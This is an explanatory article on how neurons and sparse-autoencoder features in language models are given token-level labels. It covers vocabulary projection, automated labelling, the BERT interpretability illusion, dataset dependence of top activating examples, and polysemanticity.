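# How token-level labels for neurons can mislead researchers about what a model represents

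## What is a token-level label, and how is it made?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. It contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Training sets their weights, and no engineer decides what each neuron should do, so researchers have to find out afterwards. This work is part of the field of interpretability, where naming neurons is one of the oldest habits. A researcher looks at the words a neuron makes more likely, or at the texts that activate it most strongly, finds that many are about cats, and labels it a "cat neuron". A name made this way is a token-level label. Such labels are quick to make and easy to remember, but researchers have changed their minds more than once about whether they describe what neurons do inside the model.

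### Tokens and the residual stream

The model receives text as tokens. Common words are single tokens, rarer words are split into fragments, and punctuation marks are separate tokens. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a vector for each one, which is an ordered list of numbers, often thousands long.

The model looks up a vector for each token and then revises it layer by layer. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward network) works on each position alone. Each block computes a vector and adds it to what is already there. The accumulated vector is called the residual stream, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a "running sum" of the components' outputs so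 far. Each token position has its own residual stream, which starts as the token's vector.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector and the stream. To compute it, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A stream that points the same way as the vector for "cat" gives "cat" a high score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

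### What one neuron does

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the older design, it has a single input vector of weights. The model takes the dot product of this vector with the residual stream at a token, then passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that token. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example. With weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is 0.666. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the example has only negative weights, so its sum on the same inputs is negative and its activation is zero.

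The neuron also has an output vector, which is fixed after training. The model multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the product to the residual stream. This is the neuron's only direct effect. Only the activation varies from token to token, so the neuron always moves the stream along the same line, by varying amounts.

Most current models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the common version, SwiGLU. Write *g* for the dot product of the residual stream with the neuron's gate vector, and *u* for its dot product with the other input vector. Then

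activation = Swish(*g*) × *u*

Swish(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, close to zero when *g* is very negative, and slightly below zero in between. If *g* = 2 and *u* = 1.5, Swish(*g*) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 2.6. If *u* is −1.5 and *g* is unchanged, the activation is about −2.6, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. At *g* = −0.5, Swish(*g*) is about −0.19, so a slightly negative *g* produces a weak activation with the opposite sign from *u*. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which it is wrong to treat Swish as a smoother ReLU, as people often do.

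The open model Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each of its 36 layers, or 442,368 in total. An anonymous website, the *Neuron Persona Library*, has an entry for every one.

Researchers single out hidden units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which it doesn't do for an arbitrary direction. Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that would keep the model's verbs in agreement with their subjects ("the parents" takes "are", "the parent" takes "is") while they held the remaining units at their average values. The sets of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP block's output, which earlier work had used to compare neurons with other units. With a better method of choosing units, around 200 hidden units reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

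### Reading the texts

One way to name a neuron is to find what activates it. Feucht and Bau describe how Dumitru Erhan did this for an image network in 2009, adjusting an arbitrary image step by step until a chosen neuron responded as strongly as possible. Text can't be adjusted gradually because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so people who study language models mostly search existing text. They run the model over a dataset, record the neuron's activation on every token, and read the passages with the highest activations, which are called the neuron's top activating examples. For *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, for instance, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) recorded activations over 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. A neuron's activation on a token also depends on everything before that token, so the passage around the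 peak is worth reading too.

A neuron whose top twenty passages all mention cats gets the label "cat". Choosing that label takes judgement, because the passages might also share a writing style, a source website or a position in the sentence, and sorting the passages doesn't by itself show which shared feature the neuron responds to.

### Reading the output vector

The other way needs no text at all. Take the neuron's output vector *w* and multiply it by the unembedding matrix *U*, as though it were a finished residual stream:

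*z* = *wU*

The result *z* has one score for each token in the vocabulary. When the activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Researchers call this method vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. A logit is a token's score before the softmax.

Suppose a model has two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens, with unembedding vectors cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and car (0, 1). If a neuron's output vector is (0.5, −0.1), dog's score is 0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.1) × 0.6 = 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.5 for cat and −0.1 for car.

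| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Added at activation 2 | Added at activation −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.34 | 0.68 | −0.68 |
| car | (0, 1) | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Anyone labelling the neuron from the score column would write "cat", or perhaps "pets". Dog scores well only because its vector is close to cat's, and a real vocabulary has many such neighbours. If the three tokens each start with a probability of one third, an activation of 2 gives cat 49%, dog 36% and car 15%. An activation of −2 reverses the order, giving car 58%, dog 24% and cat 18%. "Cat" is then the worst of the three possible labels, although the output vector has not changed.

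*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this through negative activations, so it adds −*w*. Somebody who projected *w* and read only the top of the token list would miss "John", which is near the bottom.

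The multiplication makes sense because the residual stream is a sum. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the results, so each neuron contributes approximately its activation times *wU* to the final scores. The contribution is approximate because the model normalises the stream (rescales it to a standard size) before the unembedding. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the same normalisation to a unit's vector before multiplying. Plain projection also leaves out how later layers respond to what the neuron added. The J-lens, a newer variant, first corrects for the average effect of those layers, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) have since refined it in *Circuits Updates*.

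Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, credit the logit lens to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who used it in 2020 to examine GPT-2's residual stream partway through the layers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the projection to the output vectors of single neurons and found that many promote concepts a person can recognise. They then used this finding to cut GPT-2's toxicity by almost half, which is decent evidence that the token lists partly reflect what the model does.

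A projection always yields ten top tokens, even for a vector of random numbers. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore measure the kurtosis of all the token scores, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest score near zero. They compared neurons that earlier work had tied to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. A coherent top ten is stronger evidence when its scores are far above the rest.

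### Letting a language model write the label

There are too many passages for people to read the top ones for each of 442,368 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The Decoder's article *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the procedure in three steps. First, GPT-4 receives text excerpts with the neuron's activations on them and writes an explanation. Second, it uses the explanation to simulate how such a neuron would fire. Third, the program scores the explanation by how closely the simulated activations match the real ones.

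OpenAI said in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of those "not very interesting". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who started the project, says it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He also estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model is different, the tools are better, and counting each sign separately splits a neuron like the "John" one into two simpler things. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on how weak an activation one counts.

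Researchers still use the same basic recipe, but they have changed what goes into the prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens of a unit's vocabulary projection, and in other runs combined projected tokens with activating texts. Avrahamy and colleagues also supply both kinds of evidence. An automated description rests on the same evidence as a hand-made label, though it may be a sentence rather than a single word, and the language model that writes it also has to infer a general idea from a handful of cases.

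### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. If that is right, the neuron is the wrong thing to label, and researchers should separate the directions before labeling anything.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to do this. It takes a vector *x* from inside the model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers *a*, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds *x* from that list as well as it can. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

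loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises differences between *x̂* and the original vector, the second penalises activity in the list, and λ sets the balance between them. The list typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the model's own vectors.

Each entry is a feature. It has an activation on every token and a fixed vector that the autoencoder adds to its copy whenever the feature is active. A neuron has the same two things, so a feature can be labelled by the same two methods. Researchers can sort texts by its activation, or multiply its vector by *U* if the autoencoder works on the residual stream or on something the model adds to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used both methods on 9,600 features and 2,560 neurons. A feature made with a ReLU has no negative activations, so its token list never flips. The copy is not exact, so a feature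 is part of an approximation of the model rather than part of the model itself, as a neuron is. Interpretability researchers use "unit" for a neuron, a feature, or any other direction they want to name.

### What the label is supposed to mean

The label "war" on a unit may mean that the unit fires on text about war, that it adds something to the residual stream that makes war-related tokens more likely, or that the model uses it in dealing with war, so that removing the unit would remove something about war from the output. Researchers can easily collect evidence for one of these claims and then write as if they had shown another.

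Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a real "war" feature for which the activating texts and the promoted tokens suggest different labels. It fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and when active, it amplifies the concept of war. A researcher would correctly label it "business competition" from the texts or "war" from the tokens, but would need both to see that it promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

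Even the claim that a neuron fires on a concept is stronger than it looks. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) takes it to mean that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. A "cat" neuron fails this test if it also fires on recipes, or if it fires on Persian cats but not tabbies. The paper separately tests the further claim that the neuron causally carries the concept through the model's computation.

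Use is the hardest of the three to infer from a list of top activating examples. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The top activating examples would look alike in both cases. The output vector would help identify the first use but probably not the second, since later layers would use the sentence count and it need not favour any particular next token. A later layer can also cancel what a neuron adds, however large the activation, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, therefore start from the circuit around a neuron in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and treat similarity among the texts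 that activate it as a secondary question. To find out what depends on a unit, researchers have to switch it off (ablation) or push it up or down (steering) in the running model and see what the model then does.

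## Why do a neuron's top examples change with the dataset?

A list of top activating examples can only contain texts from the dataset that the researcher searched. If the dataset has no poetry, no poem will appear on the list, however strongly poems would activate the neuron. Using a larger dataset may not be enough to solve the problem. In 2021, seven researchers at Google found that the top examples for one unit in a language model showed a clear pattern in one dataset and an equally clear but unrelated pattern in another.

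### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They first sorted 164,246 questions from the website Quora by how strongly each one activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The top questions were all about the meaning of a song, one each by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The obvious label for the neuron is "song titles", or perhaps "questions about the meaning of something".

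They then ran the same model on 58,645 passages from Wikipedia. Neuron 221's top sentences now opened with a date, and described events such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber, Everton entering talks about a stadium, and the manager of Queen announcing a record contract. In the top examples from 198,085 sentences of online novels, characters pulled a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a plausible label and had no reason to doubt it.

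Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, a pattern that looks like a unit's meaning but depends on the dataset. They also used the word "neuron" unusually. BERT adds a marker to the start of every input, and they used the final-layer vector at that marker as a summary of the whole sentence. They counted each of the vector's 768 positions as a neuron. Neuron 221 is therefore one coordinate of a sentence vector rather than a hidden unit of an MLP layer, which substantially affects how widely the result applies.

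### Patterns in random directions

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team added a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences in four corpora. They picked neurons at random and, for each one, took the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most. They did the same for random directions, ranking the sentences by their dot product with a random vector. As a baseline, they also drew sets of ten sentences without ranking them.

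Two annotators read each set and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as their length or the phrase "coat of arms". They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were reading top examples or a random draw.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
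|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a coordinate | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.8 |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.9 |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.1 |

The random directions, which training did nothing to single out, gave patterns about as often as the model's own coordinates did, and those patterns covered about as many of the ten sentences. So, at least for this kind of unit, a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is not evidence that the researcher has found something the model uses as a unit. The patterns also changed with the dataset. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four corpora.

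The samples are small, with only five to eight coordinate sets from each corpus. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A standard 95% interval runs from about 61% to 91% for 20 out of 25, and from about 66% to 91% for 27 out of 33. Coordinates could be 20 points better or worse than random directions, and the study could easily have missed it. The gap between either of them and the random draws is much too large for the small samples to put it in doubt.

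### Why the pattern changes

Part of the reason is that BERT's vectors for sentences from different corpora barely overlap. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from based on its vector, and a two-dimensional map of the vectors showed four separate clusters.

Suppose a sentence vector had only two coordinates and a researcher wanted to label the first. In the Quora dataset, the questions with the highest first coordinate are about songs, at (0.6, 3), while in the Wikipedia dataset the top sentences open with dates, at (0.6, −3). The two groups have the same activation but are six units apart, and the researcher can't see that distance by ranking sentences on the first coordinate alone. In BERT, ranking sentences on one coordinate leaves out the other 767.

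Merging the corpora wouldn't necessarily help. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the top ten activations for each coordinate and each pair of corpora, and found overlap in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other. If a researcher pooled the two corpora in one of these cases, the top ten would come entirely from one corpus, and the pattern from the other would not show up even though it still exists.

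### Why there is a pattern at all

Separate regions explain why the lists differ, but not why a random direction should give a coherent list.

The proposed explanation is that BERT puts similar sentences close together, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a neighbourhood of sentences that resemble one another. The paper distinguishes three ways such a space could contain a concept. A *global concept* has a direction along which sentences about, say, mathematics become more common from any starting point. A *dataset-level concept* has a direction that works only within the region one corpus occupies. A *local concept* is just a cluster. For example, many formulas surround the sentence "e=mc²", but there is no direction along which formulas steadily become more common.

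All three can fill a top ten with mathematics. "Mathematics" is a fair name for the coordinate only if the concept is global.

To test whether local clusters were behind the annotators' patterns, the team compared two sets of similarities, measured as dot products between sentence vectors. One set came from pairs of sentences within the top ten. The other came from each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. If the top ten is really a single neighbourhood, the two sets should look alike. They made a histogram of each and computed a locality score:

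*L* = Σ min(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*)) / Σ max(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*))

Here *h*₁(*i*) and *h*₂(*i*) are the heights of bar *i* in the two histograms, and *L* is 1 when the histograms are identical. If one histogram has bars of 2, 3 and 5 and the other has bars of 4, 3 and 3, the smaller values from each pair of bars add up to 8 and the larger ones to 12, so *L* is 0.67.

Directions that the annotators had found meaningful scored 0.026 on average and meaningless ones scored 0.010, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0004). The difference was clearer in the Quora questions and the novels than in the two Wikipedia corpora, where it fell short of the usual 5% threshold. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from local geometry, which seems a bit strong for scores so close to zero. The absolute values probably depend on how narrow the histogram bars are,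 so the comparison is more informative than either number. It supports the claim that neighbourhoods contribute but doesn't show how much. The score also can't distinguish a local concept from a global one, since both would make the top sentences similar. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that a global concept wouldn't change from corpus to corpus, which is reasonable for units like neuron 221.

Outliers do not fully explain the illusion, which persisted in the Quora corpus after the 1% of questions farthest from the rest were removed, and then the farthest 10%. They did fill many of the top-ten places, with the farthest 1% taking 48% of them. One question, about a word in a Dr. Dre lyric, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. The three questions that appeared most often were two about songs and one about a television show, with titles or lyrics in quotation marks. Neuron 221's "song"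 pattern therefore seems even less likely to reflect something specific to that neuron.

The annotators probably imagined some of the patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 in 25. When they read 29 sets of ten random sentences, they agreed on a pattern in only 4 sets, but in 11 more, one of them saw a pattern and the other didn't. On average, a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets, and this is the more relevant rate for a researcher who labels neurons alone.

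### Some directions do hold across corpora

The same paper also has evidence that coordinates carry some stable information. For this test, the team used whole corpora instead of top tens, and examined the 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in all four corpora. They sorted the sentences by a coordinate's value, cut the ranking into fifths, and counted how often a given token appeared in each fifth. They called a coordinate-token pair monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" becomes steadily rarer as coordinate 275 increases.

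| Corpora in which the pair had to be monotonic | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five counts in random order are monotonic 2 times in 120, or 1.7% of the time. That is the chance rate for one corpus, so it is the wrong baseline for the 1.9% of pairs in the last row, which are monotonic in all four corpora. The chance of that happening in four independent corpora is about one in thirteen million. Even given the high single-corpus rates, only about 0.5% of pairs would be monotonic in all four if the corpora were independent, and the actual share is nearly four times that.

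So global directions exist in BERT, but only 6% to 8% of the trends found in any one corpus held in all four. This is likely an undercount, because a token with 100 occurrences has about 20 in each fifth, and ordinary noise can interrupt a steady rise. The tokens whose trends held most often were common words such as "can", which was monotonic on 120 coordinates, and "is", on 99. "God" was monotonic on 76.

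A list of ten sentences is a poor way to find these directions, because a reader can miss a real direction or see one that doesn't exist. The paper describes a hypothetical coordinate that blends ten global concepts, in a corpus where each sentence expresses one concept. The top ten sentences might include one for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

### Does the result apply to MLP neurons?

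People have often cited the study as though it were about MLP neurons. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) included it among seven papers chosen for analysing neurons in feed-forward layers. Shone and Dunlap list the study among the reasons interpretability researchers moved from neurons to learned features and other directions.

The random-direction result transfers least well to hidden units. Unlike a hidden unit, a coordinate of the final sentence vector has no nonlinear function of its own, so it isn't very surprising that a random direction does just as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurred there too, but they left a full analysis to others.

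The problem of separate regions could affect any unit, but it may be easier to notice in a hidden neuron. BERT's coordinates typically take values between −1 and 1 and are seldom exactly zero, so the top ten examples in every corpus have sizable activations. A ReLU neuron can output exactly zero, so if a corpus lacks whatever the neuron responds to, its highest activations there may be tiny compared with those in other corpora, and a researcher who compares them will notice. This comparison doesn't help when the neuron responds strongly to two different things, or when its weak activations also matter.

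Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that next-token neurons may not be subject to the illusion at all, because they should promote the same token whatever the text is about. A next-token neuron's output vector closely matches the vector of a single token, so a strong activation pushes the model towards that token. They studied the 40 best matches in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large.

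Their neuron for "number" shows how a neuron's top examples could change with the dataset. Some of its top prompts are about rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and others are about identification, as in "passport number". Different attention heads activate the neuron in the two cases. A researcher using a corpus of music journalism might label the neuron "chart positions", while one using a corpus of official forms might label it "identity documents". The label "promotes 'number'" would be right for both corpora.

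Neo and colleagues also searched the Pile, which mixes code, books, academic writing and other sources. They counted how many of its component datasets appeared in the top prompts for each of 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head. Every set of prompts came from at least two datasets, and 36 of the 50 sets came from four or more. This is encouraging, but they never labelled the same neuron separately on each dataset, as a repeat of the BERT experiment would require. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. They also chose their 200 neurons, out of roughly 184,000 in the model, because each neuron's output matched a token. A neuron in an early or middle layer may have no such token to base a label on.

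### Newer models and sparse autoencoder features

Labels for current models often come from one collection of text. For example, Neuronpedia, a public directory of labelled features, gives a feature in layer 32 of Qwen3-32B the automated description "parts or units". Its examples for this feature come from 16,384 passages of the Pile, each 128 tokens long, for a total of about 2.1 million tokens. The Pile is much more varied than a set of Quora questions, but 128 tokens is only about a paragraph, so nobody could tell from these passages whether the feature responds to text several pages back.

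The experiment on a recent model that comes closest to the BERT study is about languages. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested Neuronpedia's labels for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and recorded which features were active on the last token of each.

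Karne then selected features that had topic labels and were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. If a label such as "diseases and conditions" is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it was inactive.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian translation | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
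|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not on the same sentence in Cyrillic Serbian. The results were nearly the same with labels written by either of two language models. Karne suspects that features work best on the kinds of text most common in training. The order of the columns fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

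Karne used English and Russian to choose the features, which favored those two languages. It therefore treats the size of the gap between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound. The gap between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither alphabet was used in the selection. That gap is absent in layer 16 and reaches a ratio of 1.35 in layer 53.

This is a milder problem than the one in BERT, where "song titles" was wrong about neuron 221. The label "Olympic athletes" seems correct but incomplete, and even in the worst column the features were active about two thirds of the time. Karne also compared the full sets of active features for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. On average, the features active on both made up 39% of those active on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Much of what these features respond to therefore stays the same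 when the language, alphabet and wording change. But Karne only checked whether features went missing and didn't look for new patterns in Serbian, so the experiment couldn't have found a feature with a second, unrelated set of top examples there.

With sparse autoencoders, the choice of dataset also matters before anyone labels the features, because the autoencoder itself is trained on a dataset. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes trying several combinations of datasets for Llama-3-8B. A collection of chatbot conversations gave the most effective features for chat applications. Goodfire was choosing features for their usefulness, so this isn't evidence that the labels were wrong, but the features available for labelling do depend partly on the autoencoder's training text.

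Later experiments with autoencoders partly parallel the findings on random directions in BERT. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which the autoencoder's directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, but worse on some other tests, including one of control over specific tasks.

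One fairly encouraging result for actual MLP neurons comes from *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which re-examined an earlier claim that a small set of neurons can detect when a model is making up an answer. Detection worked in both models tested, Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, and on all three sets of questions, but how well it worked varied a lot. In Gemma, the reported gain in AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates true cases from false ones, was 0.474 on biomedical questions and only 0.128 on a set of general ones. These neurons also worked as a group, so the result is weaker evidence about the label of any one of them.

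### The argument over which texts to test

In autumn 2026, Cammarata, Tigges and their colleagues at Goodfire argued that neurons in modern models are much easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) and asked which prompts and documents it was based on.

People wanted interpretability to explain, or even predict, the unexpected and sometimes harmful things language models do in unfamiliar situations. Success on ordinary documents doesn't yet show that a neuron label can do this. On ordinary documents, a person may be able to guess what the model will do by reading the prompt, so testingthewaters suggests asking whether the explanation is any more informative than the prompt.

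The post names five kinds of text worth trying:

- prompts containing a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot
- gibberish
- "glitch tokens" and other strings that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

It reports no experiment, so it gives a reason to check the labels but is not evidence that they fail. The BERT result and Karne's result strengthen that reason.

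Tigges and colleagues have a partial answer. Their corpus had 10 billion tokens, thousands of times as many as the Neuronpedia page uses. They also had a language model write new text from a neuron's description, and this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus. The description therefore predicted activation on text that nobody had searched. Nobody could use the label "song titles" this way if it only reflected which songs Quora users happened to ask about.

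Text written to fit a neuron's description can show that the described thing activates the neuron, but not that nothing else does. Such text also shows that the top examples from 10 billion tokens were not the neuron's true maximum. Tigges and colleagues' judge model could tell from a description whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, which seldom contains a jailbreak or a glitch token. They also describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a researcher may find sooner in a corpus with more text about weather.

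## Does a label hold beyond a neuron's strongest activations?

A bigger corpus can put new texts at the top of a neuron's list, but the list still shows only the strongest activations, which are a small fraction of the total. The exploratory forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, activate above a threshold on 10% to 25% of tokens. At that rate, each neuron would activate on 200,000 to 500,000 tokens in a dataset of 2 million, and a researcher might read twenty of those examples.

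### A neuron for song lyrics

A hypothetical neuron fires on 10,000 tokens of a corpus. Of these, 2,000 are in song lyrics, with activations spread evenly from 1 to 11 (average 6). The other 8,000 are in other kinds of text, with activations spread evenly from 0 to 2 (average 1). The 20 strongest activations are all in lyrics, so a researcher labels the neuron "song lyrics".

How much a label covers depends on the measure. This label covers 20% of the neuron's firings but 60% of its total activation, because the activations on lyrics add up to 12,000 and the others to 8,000.

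| What the researcher counts | Share that is lyrics |
|---|---|
| The top 20 examples | 100% |
| All firings above 2 | 100% |
| An equal sample from each of 11 equal bands of activation | 82% |
| Total activation | 60% |
| All firings | 20% |

Which measure to use depends on what the label is for. Counting firings suits someone who wants to flag lyrics whenever the neuron fires, and it shows that four in five flags would be wrong. Flagging only activations above 2 would give no false flags, but it would miss a tenth of the lyric tokens on which the neuron fires. Total activation is the better measure of what the neuron mostly adds to the residual stream, because the neuron adds its output vector multiplied by its activation.

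A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so the researcher has to pick a threshold before counting firings. The 20% figure would change with that threshold.

These percentages don't show what the other 8,000 tokens are. The label "song lyrics" is slightly too narrow if they come from poems and concert reviews, but misleading if they come from tax forms and computer code. How common lyrics are also matters. If one token in a thousand belongs to a song, 10,000 random tokens would include about ten from lyrics, so 2,000 is far more than chance would produce.

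### Cats, cars and superposition

The best-known neuron with unrelated meanings is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which persuaded them that it wasn't responding to some subtle resemblance between cats and cars. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections between them, and a researcher can't examine any one separately.

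Their explanation was superposition, with each feature spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents cats as (1, 0), cars as (0, 1) and songs as (0.6, 0.6). The first neuron's top examples are all cats and the second neuron's are all cars, because both neurons fire more weakly on songs. A researcher who read only those examples wouldn't learn that the layer represents songs. A later layer can still detect a song, because both neurons fire. It might also misclassify a cat next to a car as a song, so superposition works best for things that seldom appear together.

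Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script and found only one Arabic text, in a list with eighteen English texts and one in Cyrillic. Even a complete set of labels made from top examples would therefore have left out Arabic. Yet a sparse autoencoder trained on the same neurons had a clear feature for Arabic script, whose direction had appreciable weights on 27 neurons.

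Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time:

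loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although there is no second neuron to spread anything over.

Even if superposition is rare in neurons, they may not have simple labels, because a neuron could still fire on two unrelated things. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it probably is rare there. Linsefors expects well-trained models to use something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Using it everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If this is right, concepts hidden from every neuron's top examples, as Arabic was, should be less common in well-trained models.

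### Reading the whole range of activations

Bricken and colleagues thought that earlier work, including their own, had relied too much on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Many neurons seem to have one meaning in those examples but have several at weaker activations. The team therefore divided the activation range of each neuron and autoencoder feature, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal bands and sampled texts from all of them. One team member scored the samples without knowing which came from neurons and which from features. The score depended on how well the texts fitted a single explanation, how specific that explanation was, and whether it agreed with the tokens the neuron or feature promoted.

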